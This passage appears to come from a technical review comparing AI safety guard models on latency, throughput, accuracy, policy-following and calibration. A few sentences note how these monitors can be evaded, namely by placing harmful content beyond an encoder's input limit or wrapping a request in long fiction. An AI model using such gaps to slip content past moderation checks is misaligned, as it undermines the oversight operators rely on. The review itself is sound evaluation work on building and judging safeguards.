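ShieldGemma is by far the largest of the four, yet it is faster than both versions of Qwen3Guard-Gen because it generates only one token. GLiGuard's headline claim of up to 16.6 times lower latency comes from the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 64 tokens. At that length, GLiGuard's latency is 3.3 times lower than ShieldGemma's.

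The Qwen3Guard times also look slow for the hardware. The two versions take almost the same time although one is twice the size of the other, so neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth can be the main limit. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes about 12 tokens at some 35 ms each, more than four times the minimum set by memory bandwidth for the larger version. The likely cause is the software, because Zaratiana and colleagues ran the generative guards with the standard generation function of Hugging Face Transformers, a general-purpose library. An engine built for serving, such as vLLM, would probably narrow the gap, so the comparison likely overstates their own model's speed advantage.

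Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the widest comparison in *REALGUARD*, which introduces a guard that reasons without writing out its reasoning. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied calibration.) They processed texts in batches of eight but do not name the GPU or give the input lengths.

| Guard | Average output tokens | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 3.1 | 29 ms |
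| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B) | 12.4 | 33 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B), verdict only | 1.3 | 34 ms |
| ThinkGuard (8B), verdict only | 7.4 | 38 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 3.4 | 62 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 12.5 | 64 ms |
| WildGuard (7B) | 20.9 | 74 ms |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 54.4 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 278.8 | 425 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 285.2 | 792 ms |

Llama Guard 3 is slightly faster than the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has a thirteenth as many parameters but generates four times as many tokens. The times for Llama Guard 3 and the larger GuardReasoner fit a fixed time of about 21 ms plus 2.7 ms per output token. That formula predicts 77 ms for WildGuard, close to the measured 74 ms. Roblox Guard takes longer than the predicted 168 ms, so something besides output length, perhaps a longer prompt, slows it down.

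YuFeng-XGuard and ThinkGuard can explain their verdicts afterwards, which takes another 1.2 and 1.5 seconds respectively, but an operator can act on the verdict without waiting for the explanation.

These times are probably not what a user would experience. To write a token every 2.7 ms, a GPU would have to read 16 gigabytes of weights at about 6 terabytes per second, three times the A100's limit. Either Liu and colleagues used a much newer GPU, or "per input" means they divided the time for each batch by eight. In the second case, a text checked by Llama Guard 3 waits about 230 ms for its whole batch to finish. Dividing by eight would also help explain why WildGuard takes 74 ms here and 744 ms in Minko and colleagues' test. The table is still useful for comparing guards with each other, but its absolute times are not reliable enough for a latency budget.

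Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a more uniform test. The company sent each guard the same 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests. It ran every guard except OpenAI's moderation model with serving engines on B200-class GPUs, which are two generations newer than the A100. It reached OpenAI's model through OpenAI's public service, so that model's time includes any delay the service adds.

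Artificial Analysis ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among the models compared, but says its analysis was independent. The test times the full response, so the times for guards that write "unsafe" and then list categories are longer than an operator would see if they stopped generation at the verdict.

### Is a classifier 100 times cheaper?

Na says that LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, needs about 100 times less inference compute than a guard that reasons first. Na reports no timings, and the figure rests on a formula:

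cost ratio ≥ (T + 1) × (size of the reasoning guard / size of the encoder)

T is the number of reasoning tokens, which Na puts on the order of 100. The reasoning guard has 1.24 billion parameters, so the size ratio is 3.14. With T = 100, the formula gives 317, which Na rounds to "two orders of magnitude".

The formula charges the reasoning guard for a full pass over the input every time it writes a token. A model without a key-value cache would work like this, but practically all serving software uses one. With caching, the arithmetic grows with the number of tokens processed. For an input of 512 tokens and an output of 100, the reasoning guard processes 612 tokens and the encoder 512:

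(612 / 512) × 3.14 = 3.75

The saving in arithmetic is therefore closer to 4-fold than 100-fold, though it is larger for short messages. In the *REALGUARD* comparison, the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner generated 279 tokens on average, which would make the saving about 21-fold for a 50-token prompt.

Waiting time isn't proportional to compute, because decode uses the GPU so inefficiently. On an A100 working at its limits, the reasoning guard would need about 4 ms for prefill and 1.2 ms for each of 100 tokens, or 128 ms in total. The encoder would need 1.3 ms, about a hundredth of that. Na's number is therefore a fair estimate of the ideal difference in waiting time, even though the formula behind it is wrong about compute.

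Real systems don't reach those limits. Every encoder in the tests above took at least 19 ms, and decode steps are also slower in practice. The closest measurement comes from a control experiment in which Liu and colleagues retrained GuardReasoner to write only its labels, about 15 tokens. The time per input fell 14-fold for the 1-billion-parameter version, from 425 to 29 ms, and 12-fold for the largest, from 792 to 68 ms. A smaller model that writes nothing should save more, so LeanGuard could plausibly cut the wait by a factor of some tens.

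The operator's cost per verdict depends on server load as well as on the design. On a busy server, the GPU processes many requests each time it reads the model's weights, so less of its computing capacity sits idle during decoding. The ratio of the two designs' costs then falls towards the ratio of the arithmetic they perform.

### Latency, throughput and the slowest requests

Latency is the time a guard takes to return a verdict on one text, and throughput is the number of texts it processes per second. Batching usually increases throughput but also increases latency. In Zaratiana and colleagues' test with 256-token texts, GLiGuard processed 34 texts per second one at a time and 253 per second in batches of 16. Each batch took about 63 ms, roughly twice as long as a single text processed alone, while throughput rose more than sevenfold.

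Batching helps most when a guard spends its time on decode. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard went from 2.5 texts per second to 19. ShieldGemma went only from 11.3 to 19.6, because nearly all its work is prefill, which already keeps the arithmetic units busy. At its theoretical peak, an A100 could prefill only about 23 such texts per second with a 27-billion-parameter model. The two guards therefore have almost the same throughput at batch size 16, although ShieldGemma is about three times faster on a single text of this length. (The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard stayed at about 2.3 texts per second at every batch size, which suggests that batching did not work for that model in this test.)

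Latency can be far higher under load than for a single request. Minko and colleagues' 147-million-parameter encoder takes 20 ms to process a single request. When they sent many simultaneous requests to a server that grouped them into batches of up to 64, it handled 194 requests per second, but the median request took 480 ms, most of it presumably spent in the queue. The P99 latency was 900 ms, meaning that one request in a hundred took at least that long.

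The choice of software affected these slow requests more than typical ones. When Minko and colleagues ran the same model in PyTorch, a standard research framework, instead of the faster TensorRT, the median latency was 570 ms but the P99 was 1,700 ms, a gap that an average would mostly hide.

A classifier's running time depends on its input, whereas a generative guard's also depends on its output. Llama Guard, for example, takes slightly longer on unsafe messages because it also outputs category codes. Reasoning guards write rationales, which vary much more in length, so their slowest requests are hard to predict. Na points out that a robot's controller, which has to act within a fixed time step, can allow for the time a single pass takes but may miss its deadline while a guard reasons.

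Slow requests also matter more when one task needs many checks. NVIDIA (2026) estimates that checking every message and tool call of an AI agent would take tens or even hundreds of decisions per session. If a session has 100 checks and their delays are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will take as long as the P99 latency or longer.

NVIDIA recommends "decision models" for this work, meaning models that output one decision with probabilities instead of a sequence of tokens. The single-pass guards described earlier use the same idea. In a post of 1 December, the company says that its Groq 3 LPX hardware runs decision models up to 20 times faster than set-ups common in the cybersecurity industry. NVIDIA sells this hardware, and the page is inconsistent about the speed-up, since an AI-generated summary there gives about 30 times for one model, Clef. The claim compares hardware,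 so it doesn't show that a decision model is faster than an ordinary guard read at its first token.

*Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026) compares a decision model called Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety, cost and latency, which is closer to the choice an operator faces. Red Hat published this comparison involving its own product, so it too has an interest in the result.

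### Hiding the input check

An operator can start the guard and the chatbot at the same moment and hold back the chatbot's first words until the guard has finished. The user then waits only for the difference:

added delay = guard latency − chatbot's time to first token (or zero, if the guard is faster)

If the chatbot takes 400 ms to produce its first token, a guard running in parallel adds no delay whether it takes 50 ms or 300 ms, but a reasoning guard that takes 800 ms adds 400 ms. In many chat products, users therefore won't notice the difference between a 20 ms encoder and a 60 ms generative guard, although it still affects the cost of running the service.

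Running the guard and the chatbot in parallel wastes the chatbot's work on every prompt that the guard blocks. Running the guard first avoids this, which Artificial Analysis lists as an advantage of early blocking. How much work this saves depends on how much of the traffic is unsafe, and for most products that share is small. When an agent runs in parallel with the guard, the operator must also hold back any action, such as sending an email, until the verdict arrives.

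The delay in a complete system can be longer than the model's own running time. According to an AI-generated summary of a test by NVIDIA, the first layer of guardrails added about half a second, and further layers added little more. Generation slowed from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second as layers were added.

### Checking the answer as it appears

The delay from an output check is harder to hide. The simplest method is to buffer the whole answer, check it and then display it. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens per second needs 10 seconds for a 500-token answer, and the user sees nothing until then. The choice of guard hardly affects the wait, since a 50 ms check brings the total to 10.05 seconds and an 800 ms check brings it to 10.8 seconds.

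To avoid the long wait, the operator can check the answer in pieces. If the system releases text in blocks of 50 tokens and the chatbot takes one second to write each block, the first words appear after one second plus the time for a check. The guard can check each later block while the user reads the previous one, as long as each check finishes within the second it takes to write the next block. A guard that writes a long rationale may not be fast enough.

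Each check should cover the whole answer so far, because a block that is harmless by itself can be harmful in context. If the guard starts over each time, it processes 50 tokens, then 100, and so on up to 500, for a total of 2,750 tokens for a 500-token answer. A decoder can keep its key-value cache and process only the new block, plus any instructions that follow the answer in its prompt. An encoder has to process everything again, because new text changes its representation of the earlier words.

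Qwen3Guard-Stream takes the decoder's advantage furthest by scoring each token as the chatbot produces it. The guard must run one decode step per token of the answer, which is inefficient. A discriminative classifier can therefore need sequential steps too when it monitors an answer in progress. At 8 ms per step, an 8-billion-parameter guard could still keep up with a chatbot that writes a token every 20 ms. ShieldHead avoids these extra decode steps by scoring hidden states that the chatbot has already computed.

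When a system streams its answers, the user may read the start of a harmful one before the guard flags it. Faster hardware cannot eliminate this risk, because the start often looks harmless. The operator can reduce the exposure by holding back a few dozen tokens, which adds a short delay before the answer appears.

### Long policies and long texts

Guards that receive a policy with each message may spend more time processing the policy than the message. If the policy has 800 tokens and the message has 100, prefill covers 900 tokens. When the policy comes first and never changes, the server can store its keys and values once and reuse them for every request, a technique called prefix caching. Prefill then covers only the message's 100 tokens.

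A server can reuse a policy's cached keys and values across messages only if the policy comes before the message in the prompt. In the set-ups that Artificial Analysis used, gpt-oss-safeguard receives its policy first, as a system prompt, so the policy can stay in the cache. Granite Guardian receives the message first and the criteria afterwards. The keys and values for the criteria depend on the message, so the server has to recompute them for each message. That order is better for applying several criteria to one message, because the checks can share the message's cache.

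GLiGuard, an encoder, processes its labels and the text together, so it repeats the work on the labels for each request. Minko and colleagues built a version that encodes labels separately and can store the results. It took 19 ms, compared with 20 ms for the ordinary version, so the benefit is small unless the list of labels is long.

Guards that apply one policy per call need more time or compute for each added policy. Going by Zaratiana and colleagues' figures, ShieldGemma would take about 550 ms to apply four policies one after another at 256 tokens, or about 230 ms in a batch of four. GLiGuard returns all its labels from one pass. Artificial Analysis gave ShieldGemma a single broad policy, so the latency it reports for ShieldGemma covers one call. An operator who wants a separate score for each harm would have to wait longer or use more hardware.

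The classifier's speed advantage over guards that write a label block shrinks as texts get longer, because prefill takes up more of the total time. GLiGuard is 16.6 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 64 tokens but only 6.6 times faster at 1,024. For an 8,000-token document, an 8-billion-parameter guard on an A100 needs at least 0.4 seconds for prefill alone, even if it writes only one token.

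Many small encoders cannot take a long document in one piece. Minko and colleagues trained theirs on at most 384 tokens, and Na's estimate of LeanGuard's cost assumes 512. Na found that 512 tokens were enough to match the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner on public benchmarks, and explained that most of the test texts are short or have the decisive content near the start, but an attacker can put that content near the end.

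If the operator cuts off the text at the limit, the guard doesn't check the rest. Splitting a 4,000-token document into eight windows covers everything and is still fast, since GLiGuard processes eight 256-token texts in about 40 ms. But the encoder classifies each window separately, so it can miss a harmful request whose parts are harmless on their own. A false alarm in any one window also flags the whole document.

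## Can small classifiers match generative guards in accuracy, and what do they give up?

On short English texts from public benchmarks, classifiers with a few hundred million parameters score about as well as generative guards with several billion. They tend to score lower than the guards on chatbot responses and on other languages, and most can apply only the categories they learned in training. A generative guard can take a new policy as text, but independent tests show it may follow that policy poorly.

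### LeanGuard

Na built LeanGuard from ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. Its three linear heads predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Na trained it on the same 127,465 examples as GuardReasoner, the generative guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Each example has labels and a written rationale, but Na used only the labels.

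The test covers 13 public datasets for three tasks: detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Na calculates an F1 for each task and averages the three.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 0.395B | 82.90 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 3B | 82.50 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 1.24B | 82.05 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 81.96 |

LeanGuard's score is the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.26. (The 83.04 in the paper's breakdown by benchmark comes from a single run.) Its 0.85-point lead over GuardReasoner-1B is larger than that variation, but GuardReasoner-1B is one released model, and nobody has measured how much its score would vary with retraining. According to a note in the paper, the results for GuardReasoner-3B and WildGuard come from an earlier publication whose scoring may differ slightly, so the 0.40-point lead over the 3B model is weak evidence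 that LeanGuard is more accurate. LeanGuard is also behind on some datasets, such as HarmBench responses, where it scores 81.6 and GuardReasoner-1B scores 84.5.

These results don't show that encoders are better than decoders. Na notes that ModernBERT's pretraining is newer, so the comparison mixes architecture with pretraining, and claims only that a small encoder is sufficient. In a closer comparison, Na trained the decoder Llama 3.2 1B on the same data to write labels without reasoning. It scored 81.42, about 1.5 points below LeanGuard, but the two models also differ in pretraining. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) argues that encoders suit this task because they use the whole text to interpret each part of it. This may be right, but Na did not test it separately.

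Na also tested LeanGuard's robustness to labeling errors by corrupting a random share of its training labels. In this single-run test, F1 fell from 83.04 with the original labels to 82.16 with 10% corrupted and 80.56 with 30%. The F1 of a 220-million-parameter generative guard based on T5 fell almost twice as fast. Na did not retrain GuardReasoner on corrupted labels, so the test doesn't show that LeanGuard is more robust than a large generative guard.

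Random labeling errors also do less harm than most real ones. If annotators mislabel texts at random, the correct examples of each kind still outnumber the wrong ones, but if they consistently mark a harmless slang word as hateful, the classifier learns the same mistake from every example containing that word.

LeanGuard needs relatively little data. It scored 81.43 with a quarter of the examples, about 32,000. Na concludes that retraining it after a policy change would take few resources, whereas a reasoning guard would also need new rationales. But someone still has to relabel the examples under the new policy.

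### Encoders that take labels as input

LeanGuard's heads have a fixed set of weights for each label, so a new label requires new weights and more training. GLiGuard avoids this by taking the labels as part of its input. The input first names each task, such as prompt safety, and lists its possible labels, with a special marker before each label. The text to classify comes last.

The encoder processes all of this together, so the hidden state at each marker reflects both the label's wording and the text. A small network then converts that state into a logit. The same network scores every label, so an operator can add a label without adding weights. Accuracy on an unfamiliar label depends on what the encoder learned in training.

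Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard, which has 0.3 billion parameters, with six generative guards. The last column is calculated from their results and leaves out SafeRLHF, one of the four response benchmarks.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompt F1 | Response F1 | Response F1 without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8B | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
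| WildGuard | 7B | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard is within two points of the best guard on prompts. Its average on responses is similarly strong but depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where it scores 84.5 and the next best guard scores 70.5. Without that benchmark, its response average is more than six points behind those of Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard. Its weakest result is on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, where it scores 74.3 compared with WildGuard's 94.7.

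The prompt average is also slightly inflated, because Zaratiana and colleagues chose GLiGuard's decision rule using the same benchmarks. The rule flags a prompt if its safety label is "unsafe" or if GLiGuard detects any harm category, and it had the best average of the four they tried. With the safety label alone, the prompt average is 87.0.

GLiNER Guard, by Minko and colleagues, similarly takes labels as input and also finds personal data such as names and addresses. It comes in two compact versions, with 145 and 147 million parameters, and a larger one called Omni, with 209 million. One compact version processes the labels and text together, while the other encodes the two separately and measures how well they match. Minko and colleagues made Omni by training GLiNER2, a general-purpose model for classification and information extraction, on safety data.

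The comparison includes prompts and responses from Aegis 2.0, which is in English, and PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. The overall average also includes StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests on which all five guards below score at least 98.5.

| Guard | Aegis prompts | Aegis responses | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 86.4 | 80.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 86.4 |
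| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 82.2 | 77.5 | 82.9 | 74.8 | 83.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 81.5 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni (0.2B) | 79.8 | 74.6 | 71.7 | 58.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77.2 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 75.3 |

Omni beats Llama Guard 3 on average with about a fortieth of the parameters, but YuFeng-XGuard, the best generative guard, leads Omni by about six points on Aegis, 14 on PolyGuard prompts and 20 on PolyGuard responses. Minko and colleagues attribute the weaker results on responses and other languages partly to their encoders' short context and partly to the lack of step-by-step generation. Training data probably matters too, since all the public safety datasets they list are in English or Russian.

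### What a written policy offers

The strongest reason to choose a generative guard is that an operator can change its rules by editing text. Safety rules differ between products, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that adapting a guard with fixed categories to a new product means retraining it. Eisele's *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (2026) describes an application that uses the same Shieldstral model for a public support desk and an internal security lab, with a different policy for each. A plan to simulate credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many accounts) may be ordinary work in the lab but out of place at the support desk.

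A policy can also contain exceptions that a category name can't express. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), ShieldGemma's hate speech policy bans racial slurs and the promotion of discrimination but allows positive references to a protected group. A classifier with only a "hate speech" label has to learn this distinction from its training data.

Generative guards can also name the rule behind a verdict. The guard in *LPG* (2026) receives a numbered list of policies and writes the numbers of any that the text violates, so an auditor can check the verdict against a specific rule. Classifiers can report categories too (GLiGuard has 14 for harm), but they can't write an explanation. Na suggests pairing a classifier with a model that writes a rationale only when someone asks for one. This would take less compute, but the rationale would come from a different model, so it might not reflect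 why the classifier flagged the text.

Large decoders also bring knowledge from pretraining, which can help with slang, politics or languages that are rare in safety datasets. Their long context can hold a detailed policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* counts 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's, both far too long for GLiNER Guard's 384-token limit.

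### Do generative guards follow an unfamiliar policy?

The most favourable results come from Mistral's *Shieldstral*, which introduces a test with 52 detailed harm categories that differ from those in the training data. The guard must answer the same question about both texts in a pair. For example, it must decide whether each text describes deliberate physical harm, when one does and the other is about kidnapping. A guard that detects harm in general, regardless of the question, would wrongly flag the second text.

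Gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, reached an F1 of 94.1 on this test, and Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, reached 91.3. The two models tied at 84.9 on ordinary text benchmarks, so the larger model's advantage appeared only with the unfamiliar categories. The test may favour Shieldstral because the same team created both the test and Shieldstral's training examples by similar methods, though with different categories and language models.

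In an experiment in the same paper, flexibility seemed to depend heavily on training data. Before safety training, the underlying model answered "no" to every question in a validation set. Training on public safety data brought F1 to 61.1. Adding 4.4 million generated examples, which teach the model to distinguish similar categories, raised it to 84.4. Merging several trained versions then raised it to 88.7.

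F1 is a misleading measure here, because about 62% of the validation questions have the answer "yes". A model that always said "yes" would have an F1 of about 77, well above the 61.1 for public data alone. Accuracy gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 62.2% | 76.7 |
| Public data only | 62.7% | 61.1 |
| With generated examples | 77.6% | 84.4 |
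| After merging | 86.1% | 88.7 |

Training on public datasets, even on 45 million examples, therefore did little for accuracy on new categories. The examples that helped were pairs in which only the question changed. That method doesn't require a decoder, so it might work for encoders that take labels as input, but *Shieldstral* doesn't include any encoders in its comparison.

Results on real social media posts are much worse. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested guards on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. The researchers gave the models Bluesky's policy and also tried Llama Guard 4 with its own categories.

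| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral base model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Replacing Llama Guard 4's own policy with Bluesky's helped, but both guards did worse than the general-purpose models they are based on. Safety training seems to have made them less responsive to other policies. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.5, reached 0.60.

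The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, because their developers designed them mainly for chatbot conversations and many of the posts include images. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by removing parts of the larger Llama 4 Scout, so the two models differ in size as well as training. The scores are also imprecise because only about 27 of the posts are unsafe.

Shieldstral's low F1 comes from false alarms. It caught nearly all the unsafe posts but flagged about a third of all posts. A higher threshold might have removed many of these false alarms.

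*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guards that accept custom policies, and found them "far from reliable" at following policies, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately improved the results. An operator with a complicated policy may therefore do better with several simple questions than with one long prompt, though each extra question adds computation and another chance of a false alarm.

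### How much flexibility can encoders recover?

Encoders that take labels as input can use a subset of the labels they were trained on. GLiGuard's training randomly removed labels and whole tasks so that the model could handle incomplete lists. Zaratiana and colleagues leave testing with other sets of moderation labels to future work.

Minko and colleagues tested GLiNER Guard on two tasks outside safety, without training it for either. Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types of request, and SST-2 involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

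| Model | Banking77 accuracy | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% |
| GLiNER2 | 70% | 86% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 59% | 74% |
| GLiNER Guard, 147M | 8% | 62% |
| GLiNER Guard, 145M | 1% | 50% |

Random guessing would give about 1% and 50%, so the smallest version can no longer use unfamiliar labels here, even though it accepts them as input. Omni keeps 84% of GLiNER2's accuracy on Banking77. Minko and colleagues recommend Omni for custom policies, and the results support choosing it over the other models in the family. But recognising a request about a lost card is easier than applying a policy with exceptions, so Omni's accuracy on a real custom policy could be much lower.

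Other designs make the policy editable without putting all of it in a prompt. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that classifies a new post by a vote over the labels of similar past cases. When the policy changes, the operator edits the library of cases without changing the models. This approach suits rules that are easier to illustrate than to define, but someone has to find and relabel the affected cases.

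*Jev-Guard* (2026) checks an AI agent's actions against an editable tree of policies. On 7,033 cases, it was 93.72% accurate, compared with 93.36% for a fine-tuned generative guard that was nearly nine times slower. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, and the two systems also had different prompts and training histories. The result is still evidence that an editable policy doesn't always require a slow generative guard.

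### Why comparisons disagree

A broader comparison of 14 open guards by Harsh and colleagues partly supports the case for small classifiers. DuoGuard, which has half a billion parameters and a classification head, reached an F1 of 69.3, well above Llama Guard 4 (46.8) and gpt-oss-safeguard (38.0) but below the best generative guards, Nemotron Safety (76.1) and Qwen3Guard (75.6). Across all 14 models, size had almost no correlation with recall. DuoGuard is a decoder, so its result isn't evidence of how encoders perform.

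The three encoders in the comparison did worse, but they are narrow models. One detects hate speech, another measures politeness, and the third, EthicalEye, detects toxic language. EthicalEye caught 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content, which reflects its training more than its architecture. The comparison did not include LeanGuard, GLiGuard or GLiNER Guard.

Gpt-oss-safeguard's score of 38.0 is far below the 83.3 that Minko and colleagues measured and the 84.9 in *Shieldstral*. Differences in how the benchmarks define "unsafe" probably explain much of the gap. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 85% of the labels are based on the automated toxicity score. Gpt-oss-safeguard flagged only 9% of the texts in the profanity category, but a guard can reasonably allow swearing under many safety policies. A guard that takes its policy from the prompt can score badly only because that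 policy doesn't match the benchmark's labels.

Classifiers can benefit when their training and test data share the same conventions. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training set and tested on several benchmarks, including WildGuard's test set. GLiNER Guard used Aegis 2.0 in the same way. The practice is legitimate, since neither model was trained on the test examples and many generative guards use the same public datasets. But these tests measure little of the broader knowledge an operator may need when its traffic differs from the benchmark data. The benchmarks' mostly short texts also suit encoders with a small input limit.

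High accuracy can also come from shortcuts. *Jev-Guard* reports 96.86% accuracy on single functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of software vulnerabilities, but exactly 50% on pairs of functions. If each pair contains one safe and one vulnerable function, a model that gave the same answer for both functions would score 50%.

Some of the benchmark labels are wrong. When Zaratiana and colleagues inspected GLiGuard's errors, they found a request for a hit man labelled safe and a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional character, labelled unsafe. They attribute a substantial share of the apparent errors to such labels. This makes a difference of one or two points between guards less meaningful.

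### Where encoders fail

GLiGuard's genuine errors follow two main patterns. First, it flags harmless text that contains alarming words. It labeled "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. Second, it misses some harmful requests. These included requests inside long fictional stories, such as one about a programmer who finds a security flaw, and a question about hitting large vehicles to "take out more cars", which contains no obvious harm word.

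Generative guards can have similar problems. Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of unsafe texts in explicit-harm categories but 83% in categories where harm is more implicit, and they suspect that it relies on keywords. No study here compares the two designs' errors on the same texts in enough detail to show whether encoders depend more on individual words.

Minko and colleagues recommend using a larger model for long outputs, texts in other languages, and responses that are hard to judge. They tested this by sending texts to YuFeng-XGuard whenever their 147-million-parameter encoder was less than 99% confident. On PolyGuard prompts, F1 rose from 66.2 for the encoder alone to 81.1, but 62% of the prompts went to the larger model. YuFeng-XGuard alone scored 85.8, so the encoder still made mistakes on prompts where it was at least 99% confident.

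## Are verdict-token probabilities calibrated?

Verdict-token probabilities are mostly not well calibrated. In published tests, many generative guards assign more than 90% probability to most of their verdicts, but are wrong more often than that implies. The degree of miscalibration is uncertain because the usual measure also depends on the test set's size, policy, and mix of safe and unsafe texts.

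### Measuring calibration

A guard is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence here means the probability of the label the guard chose. With two labels it is never below 0.5, and an unsafe score of 0.1 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.9. If ŷ is the guard's label, y the true label and p̂ the confidence, calibration means that

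P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p

Few texts share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort verdicts into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated guard lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident guard lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

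ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Take 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence range | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.98 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

ECE = 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.156, or 15.6%

Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can never add more to ECE than the guard's error rate, which is 25% in this example.

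A low ECE doesn't mean that a guard is useful. If 10% of messages are unsafe, a guard that gives every message an unsafe score of 0.1 has an ECE of zero and detects nothing. Two other measures take account of how well the scores separate the classes. In both, p is the unsafe score, and y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one:

- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)².
- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(probability given to the true label).

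Lower is better for both. A guard that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.69.

NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An unsafe text given a 0.01 probability of being unsafe adds 0.98 to the Brier average and 4.6 to the NLL average. At a probability of 0.0001, the Brier contribution barely changes, but the NLL contribution doubles to 9.2. In tests by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had similar ECEs (12.7% and 11.9%) and similar Brier scores (0.127 and 0.119), but Llama Guard 4's NLL was 1.69 and ShieldGemma's was 0.40. Llama Guard 4's NLL was worse than that of a guard that always answers 0.5, presumably because it was almost certain of some of its wrong answers.

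### Nine guards on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine generative guards on twelve public datasets. They used verdict-token scores and sorted the verdicts into 15 bins. They left out ShieldGemma, which applies one policy per call, and commercial APIs, whose scores may not be probabilities.

The table gives average ECE in percent. The middle column, calculated from their results, omits two of the seven prompt datasets because those contain only harmful prompts.

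| Guard | Prompts, all seven datasets | Prompts, five mixed datasets | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | – | – | 17.8 |
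| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | – | – | 28.0 |

Even the lowest average calibration errors, 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, are above the 10% that Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of poor calibration. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts with more than 90% confidence. Liu and colleagues describe six of the nine guards as overconfident, all but MD-Judge and the two versions of Aegis Guard.

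The two datasets with only harmful prompts distort the averages in the first column. On such data, ECE mostly reflects missed harmful prompts, and a guard that flagged everything with full confidence would get a perfect score of zero. Llama Guard's ECE was 68.1% on one of them, a set of HarmBench prompts, while WildGuard's was 6.3%. Without these datasets, the permissive Aegis Guard has the lowest average instead of WildGuard, and the six guards are only about five points apart.

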